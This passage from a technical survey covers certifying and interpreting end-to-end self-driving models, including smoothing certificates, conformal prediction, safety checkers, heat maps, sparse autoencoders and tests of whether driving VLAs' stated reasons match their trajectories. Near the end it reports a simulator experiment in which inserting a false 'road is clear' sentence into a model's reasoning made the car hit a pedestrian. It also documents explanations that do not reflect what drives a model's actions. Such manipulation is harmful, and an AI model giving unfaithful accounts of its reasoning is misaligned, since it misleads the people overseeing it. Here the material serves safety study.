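An end-to-end network may never output a distance for a contract to refer to. Researchers have instead adapted randomized smoothing to learned policies, which turn each observation directly into an action.

CROP, a method from 2021, applies to policies that give every possible action a value and choose the highest. It averages these values over noisy copies of the observation. A larger lead for the best action guarantees the same choice under larger changes to the observation. If an attacker stays within the guaranteed limit at every step, the policy takes the same actions as it would without the attack, and in a deterministic simulator the whole drive is unchanged. Where an attack could change the action, CROP follows each possible branch and reports the lowest total reward it finds. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length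 of the drive. The experiments covered two Atari games, a pole-balancing task and a simple highway simulator.

Policy smoothing, from the same year, certifies the total reward directly and lets individual actions change. The policy adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. Suppose a simulated drive ends without a crash with probability p. If an attacker's changes over the entire drive have a combined ℓ2 norm of at most B, the probability of no crash is still at least

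Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

With p = 0.99 and B = σ = 0.3 m, this is about 91%. The proof holds even if the attacker watches the policy's earlier actions and adapts. But B is a budget for the whole drive, so if the policy receives one distance per step for 100 steps, an attacker who spreads the budget evenly can change each distance by only 3 cm. With camera images, the budget must also cover every pixel. The experiments used Atari games, pole balancing and a toy car on a hill.

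Both methods certify rewards in a simulator. A high total reward implies safe driving only if a single crash would lower the reward below the certified level.

### Conformal prediction sets as planner inputs

Conformal prediction works with a network of any size and gives a planner a set of possible outcomes. Suppose engineers have 999 recorded distance measurements and know the true distances. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and find that the 950th is 2 m. The interval of ±2 m around the next measurement then contains the true distance with probability at least 95%.

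This requires exchangeability, meaning that the recorded cases and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Driving data often break this assumption. At ten frames per second, 999 successive frames cover less than two minutes of one drive and provide little information about other streets. Summer recordings poorly represent conditions in the first snowfall. A new planner that brakes earlier will also produce different distances from those in the recordings, so using the intervals can itself invalidate them.

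Even with exchangeable data, the 95% is only an average. If a tenth of the driving is on rainy nights, coverage could be 59% on those nights and 99% in other conditions.

A planner also has to decide what to do about outcomes outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, prove that if the set misses the truth with probability at most α, the worst possible expected loss of an action is

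worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term counts only if it is positive. They tried this on BDD100K, a collection of street images, using a YOLO11 detector to estimate whether something is close ahead, to the left or to the right. The planner can stop, steer left, steer right or keep going. A collision costs 60, while unnecessary stops and turns cost between 5 and 6.

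Suppose the prediction set contains two possibilities, an empty road and an obstacle directly ahead. With α = 0.05, their costs give:

| Action | Worst loss inside the set | Worst loss outside the set | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Steer left or right | 5 | 65 | 8 |
| Keep going | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A planner that uses only the set would steer, because 5 is less than 6. The new rule stops the car because there might still be a vehicle in the next lane.

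In the experiment, no alternative had lower losses than the full method, and its actions led to collisions less often than those of the earlier rule that ignores outcomes outside the set. That rule's losses began to rise once α exceeded about 0.03.

Wang and Dobriban call the experiment a toy, and it involves no driving. Each decision concerns a single image and has no effect on the next one. They split the images at random, which makes the data exchangeable, unlike data from a real drive. Their scoring also assumes that stopping never causes a collision, so the experiment favours cautious rules more than driving on a motorway with a lorry close behind would.

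### Safety envelopes and small checkers

Another option is to accept that the planner may be wrong and add a simpler system that can overrule it. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. If the simple system is reliable and can always take over in time, engineers have to verify only that system.

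Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye proposed in 2017, defines such limits for cars. For a car following another at speed v behind a leader at speed w, the minimum gap is roughly

vt + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where t is the reaction time, b is how hard the following car will brake at least, and B is how hard the leader might brake at most. (The full formula also allows for the following car accelerating during its reaction time.) At 20 m/s for both cars, with t = 0.5 s, b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 18.3 m. If the gap gets any smaller, the car has to brake.

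The formula is easy to verify, but its inputs come from perception. If the leader is actually travelling at 15 m/s, the car needs a gap of 29.3 m, and a checker given the wrong speed will approve a gap 11 m too short. Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues argue in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* that cars rarely miscalculate stopping distances and far more often fail to detect an obstacle. They cite a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements (cases where automated driving ended early) that traced 21% directly to perception errors.

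Giving the checker its own simple perception system doesn't solve this. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) argues that a conventional checker can't be simple enough to verify while also avoiding unnecessary braking and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, a LiDAR receives reflections from snowflakes, so the checker has to ignore some nearby points to avoid braking for them. If it brakes only when at least 10% of the points are close, it could miss a motorcycle that produces fewer, and with a higher threshold it would miss larger obstacles. Software that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles would be too complex to verify.

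Their solution requires the main system to submit, along with each action, a selection of LiDAR readings as evidence that the path is clear. They call this evidence a certificate, but it concerns one moment of driving and not a set of inputs. A reading from a distant surface shows that nothing blocked the laser on the way. In snow, the main system can use complex software to pick out the beams that passed between the flakes, and the checker only has to confirm that enough of them cover the path. The sensor digitally signs every reading, so the main system can't fake any. If the evidence is missing or inadequate, the checker brakes.

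This removes the neural networks from the part of the system that engineers have to trust, but the size of the obstacles it can rule out depends on the LiDAR's beam spacing. With beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, the gaps between them at 43.3 m are about 15 cm wide and 30 cm high. The signature proves only that a reading came from the sensor. If an attacker's laser creates a false return from behind a pedestrian, the sensor will still sign it.

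Guajardo and colleagues' version also requires the main system to group the LiDAR points into objects. The checker tests whether each group is connected and moves consistently, whether any part of the view is missing, whether points labelled as road are at ground level, and whether every object is beyond the stopping distance. In a simulation modelled on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road, the checker found the bicycle too close and would have triggered emergency braking. But the main system had identified the bicycle's points correctly in that example, so the result doesn't show that the checker would catch a pedestrian the main system had missed. The checks also don't yet allow for sensor noise or missing points.

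LiDAR evidence can show that the path is clear now, but not that a traffic light is red or that a child is about to run out from behind a van. Some of these tasks need a camera, so the checker has to evaluate an image. Jackson and colleagues designed image-based evidence for lane markings, but in 2021 they had not yet formally verified the checks.

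## Testing heat maps and internal concepts against the driving model

A checker can stop a car from following a bad plan even if no one knows why the planner chose it. To correct the planner, engineers need to know what in the input led to the plan. They often start with an attribution map, a heat map that scores how much each part of the input contributed to one output number.

A network might output a brake value of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a pedestrian steps onto a painted crosswalk. A heat map that shows the pedestrian in bright red is plausible, but its appearance doesn't reveal whether it is faithful to how the network computed that value.

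### Gradients, occlusion and attention

A gradient map scores pixel i by the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the brake value f would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The slope doesn't show what the car would do without the pedestrian. If the brake value is already near its maximum, making the pedestrian slightly clearer barely changes it, so the slopes at the pedestrian's pixels can be close to zero.

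Relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides the output among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. If two units contributed 0.6 and 0.2 to the brake value, they receive 75% and 25% of that value.

To make an occlusion map, a program covers one region of the image at a time, usually with grey, and records how far the brake value falls. This is closer to what engineers want to know, but the network has to run once for each region. It may also react to the cover itself, because a grey rectangle in the lane looks a bit like the back of a lorry.

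Attention maps need almost no extra computation because they display the weights a transformer already calculates for image patches when it combines them for the next layer. They show which patches the network took information from, but not how it used that information. Later layers may not use it at all, and an earlier layer may already have copied details of the pedestrian into a neighbouring patch.

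Contributions to steering can cancel out. If a parked van pushes the steering value 0.2 to the left and a cyclist pushes it 0.2 to the right, the car goes straight. A heat map that leaves out the direction of each contribution makes the two look like reasons for the same manoeuvre.

### Tests that a map can fail

The deletion test removes regions in the order of their scores, highest first, and averages the outputs:

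D = [ f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ) ] / n

Here xₖ is the image without its k highest-scoring regions. A lower D is better because removing the most important regions should make the brake value drop sharply early on.

Suppose the painted crosswalk contributes 0.6 to the brake value, the pedestrian 0.1, a parked car 0.1 and the sky nothing. Two maps rank the regions differently:

| Map's ranking | Brake value after each removal | D |
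|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, crosswalk, car, sky | 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.20 |
| Crosswalk, pedestrian, car, sky | 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.075 |

The first map looks right to a person, but the second is more faithful. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the regions back, so a higher average is better. The first map averages 0.60 and the second averages 0.725.

The results of both tests depend on what replaces the deleted regions, as with occlusion. The tests are also less informative when one cue can substitute for another. If the network outputs 0.8 whenever the image contains a pedestrian or a crosswalk, removing only one of them does not change the output, so ranking the pedestrian first gets the same score as ranking the crosswalk first.

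Adebayo and colleagues introduced a different check in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the heat maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely. Plain gradient maps did, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, because they mostly traced the edges in the image. This check is only a minimum requirement, since a map that changes may still explain the network poorly.

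Engineers can also test stability by altering the input slightly and comparing the maps. The small network used earlier to explain bound propagation shows what can happen:

y = relu(x1 − x2) − relu(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.15

With x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.399, the slopes are 1 and −1, so both inputs seem equally important. Raising x2 to 0.401 switches on the second ReLU and changes the slopes to 0 and −2. The output changes by only 0.003, but x1 now appears irrelevant. Both maps show the correct slopes, so an unstable map can be accurate and still be a poor guide to nearby inputs. Stability alone doesn't make a map useful either, because a map that never changes is stable but worthless.

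### Models that copy their own past motion

Imitation learning can reward a network for ignoring the road. If a driver brakes 20 times in an hour recorded at ten frames per second, the brake goes on or off in only 40 of the 36,000 frames. A network that repeats the previous action would therefore match the driver 99.9% of the time, but in a real car it would never start to brake.

Researchers call this causal confusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the classic example of a network that sees the dashboard as well as the road and learns to brake whenever the brake indicator light is on. The hazard on the road caused both the driver's braking and the light, but the light is the easier cue to learn.

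Hiding the dashboard doesn't solve the problem, because many planners also receive the car's speed and recent motion as numbers. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes how access to these numbers lets a planner plan without relying on the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier work that achieved competitive driving results using only the car's own state and a navigation command. Camera images can also reveal past motion. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) explains that when a network combines several frames, the shift of irrelevant background features between them shows how the car has been moving.

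A heat map can easily hide this. Suppose that

brake value = 0.95 × previous brake value + 0.05 × evidence of a pedestrian

Almost all of the braking comes from the car's recent motion, which the heat map doesn't show. The pedestrian still stands out on the map because it is the only part of the image that affects the braking, and plotting software usually rescales a map so that its highest score is bright red. The map can also pass the deletion test, because it ranks the image regions correctly. To detect the effect of the car's motion, an engineer has to score the non-image inputs too, or keep the image fixed and change the recent motion.

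Training can reduce the problem. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), the planner ChauffeurNet randomly dropped the car's past motion during training so that the network couldn't rely on it. Another common remedy is to give the network a single frame, though one frame doesn't show how fast a pedestrian is walking. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* still lists shortcut learning as an open problem.

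### Maps that cover the right objects

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to get better maps by changing the training. Their starting point was TCP, a network that drives with one camera. Its feature maps are grids of internal values that correspond to regions of the image. They added a training term that rewards the network when different feature maps peak in different places, and called the result DTCP. Both networks drove in the CARLA simulator, on a set of test routes and on the secret routes of a public leaderboard:

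| | TCP, test routes | DTCP, test routes | TCP, leaderboard | DTCP, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 53.1 | 61.9 | 58.6 | 70.7 |
| Share of route completed | 88% | 98% | 83% | 96% |
| Red lights run per km | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
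| Stop-sign infractions per km | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

DTCP drove better overall, though it had more vehicle collisions on the leaderboard and did worse at stop signs on the test routes. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the stop-sign result to speed. The simulator requires the car to slow to 2 m/s inside a marked area, and TCP, which drove hesitantly, did this more often by accident. If so, infraction counts can improve or worsen for reasons largely unrelated to what the network detects, which also makes the other rows harder to interpret.

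The evidence that DTCP is more interpretable is much weaker. In one simulated town, its heat maps covered 30% of the area of pedestrians, vehicles and other relevant objects, compared with 9% for TCP. But for both models, about 2% of the highlighted area fell on such objects. DTCP's maps must therefore highlight roughly three times as much area, so they may cover more of the relevant objects simply because they cover more of the image.

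Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also compared the amount of highlighting with the steering. For one of the network's two outputs, they report that DTCP's highlighting explains three times as much of the variation in steering as TCP's. But their correlations, 0.122 for DTCP and −0.223 for TCP, imply that DTCP's highlighting explains less than a third as much as TCP's.

The maps come from EigenCAM, which summarises the image encoder's internal values without using the steering or brake output. Two networks with the same encoder would get the same map even if one braked and the other accelerated. None of these measurements changes a region of the image and checks whether the car steers differently, so they test whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

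Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, also measure agreement with people. Their network picks an action and a reason, and its score is higher when both match human labels. There are 33 permitted pairs, such as "stop" and "obstacle: person". But the network feeds its decision into the part that selects the reason, so the reason can't have caused the decision, even when it matches the label.

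### Sparse autoencoders inside a planner

Heat maps show where in the image a network found something, but not what it found. Sparse autoencoders are meant to fill that gap. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the values x in one layer of the first network as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ Dz, with most of the weights in z equal to zero

Researchers hope each direction stands for one concept, such as "car ahead", and call the corresponding entry of z a neuron of the autoencoder.

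In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained autoencoders for two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad, placing each one just before the module that scores candidate trajectories. GTRS suits this kind of analysis because it predicts separate scores for factors such as progress, collisions, traffic lights and staying on the road. The autoencoder they chose for GTRS has 256 neurons, at most 64 of which are active at once.

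Labeling a neuron involved collecting the scenes that activate it most strongly, grouping neurons that tend to be active together, and computing heat maps for single neurons. In one scene, two neurons responded to the car ahead, one in each of the two time steps that GTRS receives. Another responded to the yellow road markings of a left turn. It was highly active but counted against the selected trajectory because the self-driving car was going straight.

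Labels like these are guesses. If every top scene for a neuron shows a stationary car at a red light, the neuron might respond to the car, its brake lights or the junction. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the heat maps can mislead too. A neuron may respond to weather or lighting, which a map can't display well, or to the car's speed, which isn't in the image. In GTRS, the image-processing layers also tend to produce bright spots in the centre of the map whatever the neuron responds to. *Concept-SAE* (2025) notes that most work on autoencoders in vision models relies on this kind of inspection instead of active tests.

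An intervention is a stronger test because it changes the neuron and measures what happens to the output. Motzkus and Bernhard define the effect of neuron i on a score f as

effect = average over scenes of | f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to its average) |

Suppose a "car ahead" neuron has the values 0, 0, 2 and 6 in four scenes, which average 2. Each unit of activation lowers the traffic-light score by 0.05. Setting the neuron to 2 changes the score by 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the average effect is 0.1. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so it would give the same result if the neuron raised the score by 0.05 per unit.

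The "car ahead" neurons influenced every score. This makes sense for progress, because a car in front limits how far one can drive. For trajectories that would hit the car in front, the same neurons influenced the collision scores much more strongly, as they should. But one of them, neuron 58, also affected the traffic-light score. Cars often queue at traffic lights, and the planner had apparently learned to treat a close car as a sign of a traffic light. A heat map of the car ahead would not reveal this form of causal confusion.

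They also found that removing the rear camera image from iPad's input changed no neuron's activation, so the planner had learned to drive without that image, at least on this dataset.

### Switching off three neurons

Motzkus and Bernhard then set three neurons in GTRS to zero (numbers 177, 59 and 71) and measured the planner's performance on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving recordings. Higher is better in every row:

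| Score | Autoencoder unchanged | Three neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The original planner, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall, so the altered version also outscores it. The intervention shows that these three directions affect which trajectory the planner selects, and that the new choices score higher on the benchmark.

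This experiment doesn't establish what the neurons mean. Motzkus and Bernhard didn't need labels to choose them. They chose neuron 177 because it had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two because they correlated with it and had a large influence themselves. The experiment didn't test the "car ahead" label or the suspicion about neuron 58 and traffic lights. The traffic-light score was already so close to its maximum that it could hardly have improved.

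The gain from zeroing the three neurons may not depend on the diagnosis either. Progress fell by 16%, so part of the improvement could come from driving more cautiously. A fair comparison would zero three other influential neurons, or make the original planner prefer slower trajectories. Changing the autoencoder alone also has a large effect. One with 128 neurons scored 0.418 and one with 1,024 scored 0.552, although both reproduced at least 98% of the variation in the layer's values. That difference of 0.134 is larger than the 0.096 gain from zeroing the neurons.

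Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as better closed-loop behaviour, but they also call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark. The result does not show whether the altered planner would recover from its own mistakes on the road.

### Editing the scene

Researchers can also change the image instead of a neuron and see how the network responds. The edited image, called a counterfactual, can itself serve as an explanation. If the car stops at a red light but drives on when only the light is changed to green, the color of the light caused the change in its decision.

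In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) apply this to a planner that receives one front camera image, the car's past motion and a route command (left, straight or right). An object detector lists what is in the scene. A vision-language model proposes a suitable edit, such as adding a pedestrian where there is a crosswalk, and an image generator makes the edit. The past motion and route command stay the same, so any change inside the planner must come from the image. Some neurons in their sparse autoencoder responded systematically to the state of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign.

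The weak point is the editing. An image generator that turns a light green may also alter the texture of the road or the reflections on a car, and the planner could be responding to those. Running the same generator with an irrelevant edit, such as repainting a distant wall, would show how much the planner reacts to editing alone. A neuron's response also doesn't guarantee a change in driving, so one has to compare the trajectories as well. (The next section covers tests that erase an object to check a model's written reasoning.)

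Gagvani and colleagues also measured how much the planner's internal state depends on the camera. They ran the planner on 9,000 images, pairing each with every combination of three route commands and two fixed motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance in the autoencoder's neurons, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the route command and the motion history. These shares depend on the combinations tested. Real driving has far fewer turns than this test, so the route command would vary less and the image would probably account for more of the variance.

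Grouping neurons that tend to be active together revealed the route command with 98.3% accuracy, without using the command as a label. But the command is one of the planner's inputs, so this shows only that the network retains this information. Past motion is also an input, which explains the separation of slow from fast driving within the "straight" scenes.

The steering tests are better evidence. Raising or lowering a single neuron's activation produced steady, predictable changes in sideways movement, curvature or braking. Together with the edited images, these tests can link a change in the scene to a neuron, and that neuron to a change in the trajectory, which a heat map can't do.

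### Do planners need autoencoders at all?

Both planner studies use sparse autoencoders on the assumption that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it uses each neuron for several. A well-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

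*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the superposition view, now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activation, taken separately) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. After ordinary improvements to the image classifier's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

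*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in another language model and raised its prediction error by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, November 2026). They still think some neurons do represent more than one concept.

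*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

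The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* that the essay's definition is too loose. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he adds that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. This objection is serious for safety work, where rare exceptions matter most.

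The sparsity results also vary with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 language models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or part of one). But the largest model in one family still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

None of these studies examined a driving planner, and they concern the hidden units inside a network's layers. Gagvani and colleagues instead decompose the values passed from one block of layers to the next, and Motzkus and Bernhard decompose the values that enter the scoring module. Even if the new view is right, the individual values at those points could still mix many concepts, and researchers would have to look at the hidden units instead.

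If a planner's hidden units are interpretable, engineers could run the same interventions on the unmodified network. This would avoid the drop from 0.524 to 0.496 caused by inserting the autoencoder into GTRS, and the results would apply to the network that drives the car. Engineers would still have to test the labels, because a neuron that mainly detects a car ahead could also have a small effect on the traffic-light score, and the images that activate it most strongly would show only cars.

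## Whether the reasons a driving model states match what it does

Engineers need access to a planner's internals to find out what its neurons respond to. A driving VLA, however, writes its reasons in ordinary language. In one scene, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that the car should nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. If such explanations were faithful, anyone could learn why the car moved by reading them.

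### How the text reaches the trajectory

AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then outputs action tokens from a fixed list of small movements. The text influences the choice of each movement the way earlier words influence the next word. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write a single sentence, and a separate action head then generates the trajectory from the language model's internal values for both the images and the sentence. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, and its planner receives a compressed planning token instead of the words. OmniDrive's planning head doesn't receive the reasoning, so editing the text couldn't change the trajectory.

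In all of these designs, information from the cameras can reach the trajectory without passing through the text. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a sequence of images, past motion, reasoning and trajectory, in which each part depends on everything before it. The action head can therefore use the images directly without relying on the stated reasoning.

Foutter and colleagues define the strictest form of faithfulness as a chain in which each step depends only on the one before. The steps run from the image to a scene description, a justification, a manoeuvre and finally the waypoints. If someone changed the manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", the model would have to turn right whatever the cameras showed.

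A real model produces both its text and its trajectory from the images, so the two can match without either influencing the other. Researchers have to test separately whether the text agrees with the action, whether changing the text changes the action, and whether the text follows the scene. For example, a model that describes a nonexistent car and brakes because of that description passes the first two tests but fails the third.

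### Editing the reasons of four models

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea ran all three kinds of test. For the text edits, they let each model write its reasoning and recorded the trajectory. They then changed the text and generated the trajectory again with the same images, past motion and random seed. They either deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, inserted a decision from another scene, negated the decision with a template, or had a language model rewrite it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".

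A model might react to any change of wording, so they also had the text paraphrased without changing its meaning. They measured the effect of an edit as

effect = movement of the trajectory after the edit − movement after the paraphrase

where "movement" is the average distance between matching waypoints of the old and new trajectories. If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.8 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 m, the effect is 0.6 m. For scale, they also blanked the cameras. The results in metres, averaged over three random seeds, were:

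| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

ORION's figures come from 799 scenes in a dataset called DriveLM, and the others from 349 real driving events in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

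AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning. The rewritten decision moved ORION's trajectory slightly less than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model to respond clearly to all three changes of meaning, and the strongest change moved its trajectory 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

Deleting the sentence stating Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed its planned path little more than rewording it did. A contradictory sentence can move the path away from the original plan, but the model plans much the same path with no sentence, presumably because the action head relies mostly on the images.

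The 19% doesn't measure how often the model follows the text. Blanking the cameras removes the model's entire view of the road, while changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the car by perhaps a metre even if the model follows the new text completely. The distance also doesn't show whether the trajectory moved in the direction the new text called for.

Tang and colleagues recommend that such tests use valid replacement text and judge the response by the manoeuvre, not the exact waypoints. The deletion and filler edits fail the first condition because AutoVLA has probably rarely seen an empty or meaningless reasoning block. Its large response to them may be a reaction to unfamiliar input rather than a sign that it needs the reasoning.

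### AutoVLA agrees with its text but barely follows it

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each car moved to the side named in the unaltered text. They used only scenes where the text specified left or right, and compared that with the side on which the trajectory ended.

| Model | Ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
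| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's figures here are for DriveLM. In 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes, it ended on the side its text stated. The Alpamayo models' text predicted the side about as well as chance.

AutoVLA's explanations agree closely with what it does, but changing the stated decision barely changes its trajectory. On the same DriveLM scenes, inserting another scene's decision moved the trajectory only 1.2 cm more than a paraphrase did, and negating the decision moved it by 1.6 cm. Even the rewritten decision had only 8% of the effect of blanking the cameras. If the text determined the trajectory, "left" and "right" should produce paths several metres apart. More likely, the text and the trajectory both follow from the images and the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives as input, so the text predicts what the car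 will do without causing it.

### Is Alpamayo's 46% a measurement error?

A bend in the road can hide a nudge when sideways movement is measured from the car's initial heading. At 10 m/s, a car travels 64 m during Alpamayo's 6.4-second trajectory. On a gentle bend with a radius of 300 m, following the road carries it almost 7 m to one side of that heading. If the text says "nudge left" on a right-hand bend and the car does so, the trajectory still ends far to the right.

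In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) found such a case, in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that the car should nudge left around a trash bin. The trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the initial heading, but relative to the lane it moved left, from 0.96 m right of centre to 0.54 m left of it. Manalu and colleagues' endpoint measure apparently counts this as a contradiction. The comparison with AutoVLA is also uneven, because a 7 m gap between "left" and "right" suggests that most of AutoVLA's cases were turns, while many of Alpamayo's were nudges.

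The language model Qwen3.5 labelled the stated directions, so any sentence it misread could also count as a mismatch. The tests were also open-loop, meaning that nobody had the car drive the trajectory to see what would happen.

Yu and colleagues had people judge Alpamayo-1.5's output with the road in view. Of 100 sentences that were sound descriptions of the scene, 74 matched the trajectory. Most of these concerned lane keeping and following another car, which are easier to carry out as stated than a nudge, so the 74% and the 46% aren't directly comparable. Still, the endpoint measure seems to understate how informative Alpamayo's text is.

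### Text that can make a car crash

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the text of ORION and the Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. Replacing a model's own text with the same text didn't change the predicted trajectory at all, so the replacement procedure itself had no effect.

For ORION, researchers took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step on an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION predicted it would travel in three seconds by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 m. The inserted text therefore affected ORION's trajectory regardless of its meaning. Even so, ORION's stated intention had matched its action more often than Alpamayo's had in most scenarios.

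Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. A false sentence about a car ahead shortened the predicted travel distance over two seconds by 0.39 m, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the car drove with the false sentence inserted at every step, it was 20 m behind the normal run after six seconds.

Yet Alpamayo-1.5's text often disagreed with its action. At 10 to 20 m from a stopped car in its lane, its stated intention matched its action only 13% of the time, compared with 92% for ORION. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it brakes early, so it is already crawling while its stated intention is still to slow down. Low agreement can therefore come from a timing mismatch, even in a model whose text influences its driving.

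That influence can be dangerous. The researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb, where the car otherwise always stopped, and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four runs. When the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, the car hit them in three of four runs. The statement had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane. A model that was faithful in Foutter and colleagues' strict sense would have hit the stopped car too. Some direct influence from the cameras helps protect against wrong text, even though it makes the text a less reliable explanation.

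Alpamayo was trained on real roads, so unfamiliar simulator images may have made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits. They disagree with Manalu and colleagues less than their wording suggests. One team calls the link strong because 0.39 m is large compared with the usual variation between predictions, while the other calls it weak because 0.64 m is small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. Both found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its text more than ORION does.

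Both also found a weaker response in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-1.5 had extra reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, which Nguyen and colleagues say was meant to bring text and action closer together. But they also say it has a stronger language model and more training data, so the extra reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

### Does the text follow the scene?

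Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera image. The model then wrote new text and planned a new trajectory. The edits were convincing. Human judges rated those from the chosen erasing tool 4.6 out of 5 on average, and the team discarded cases with visible traces. They used 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

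The new text never implied that the erased object was still present. But the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues describe such cases without counting them, so their frequency is unknown. Road bends could mislead an observer here too.

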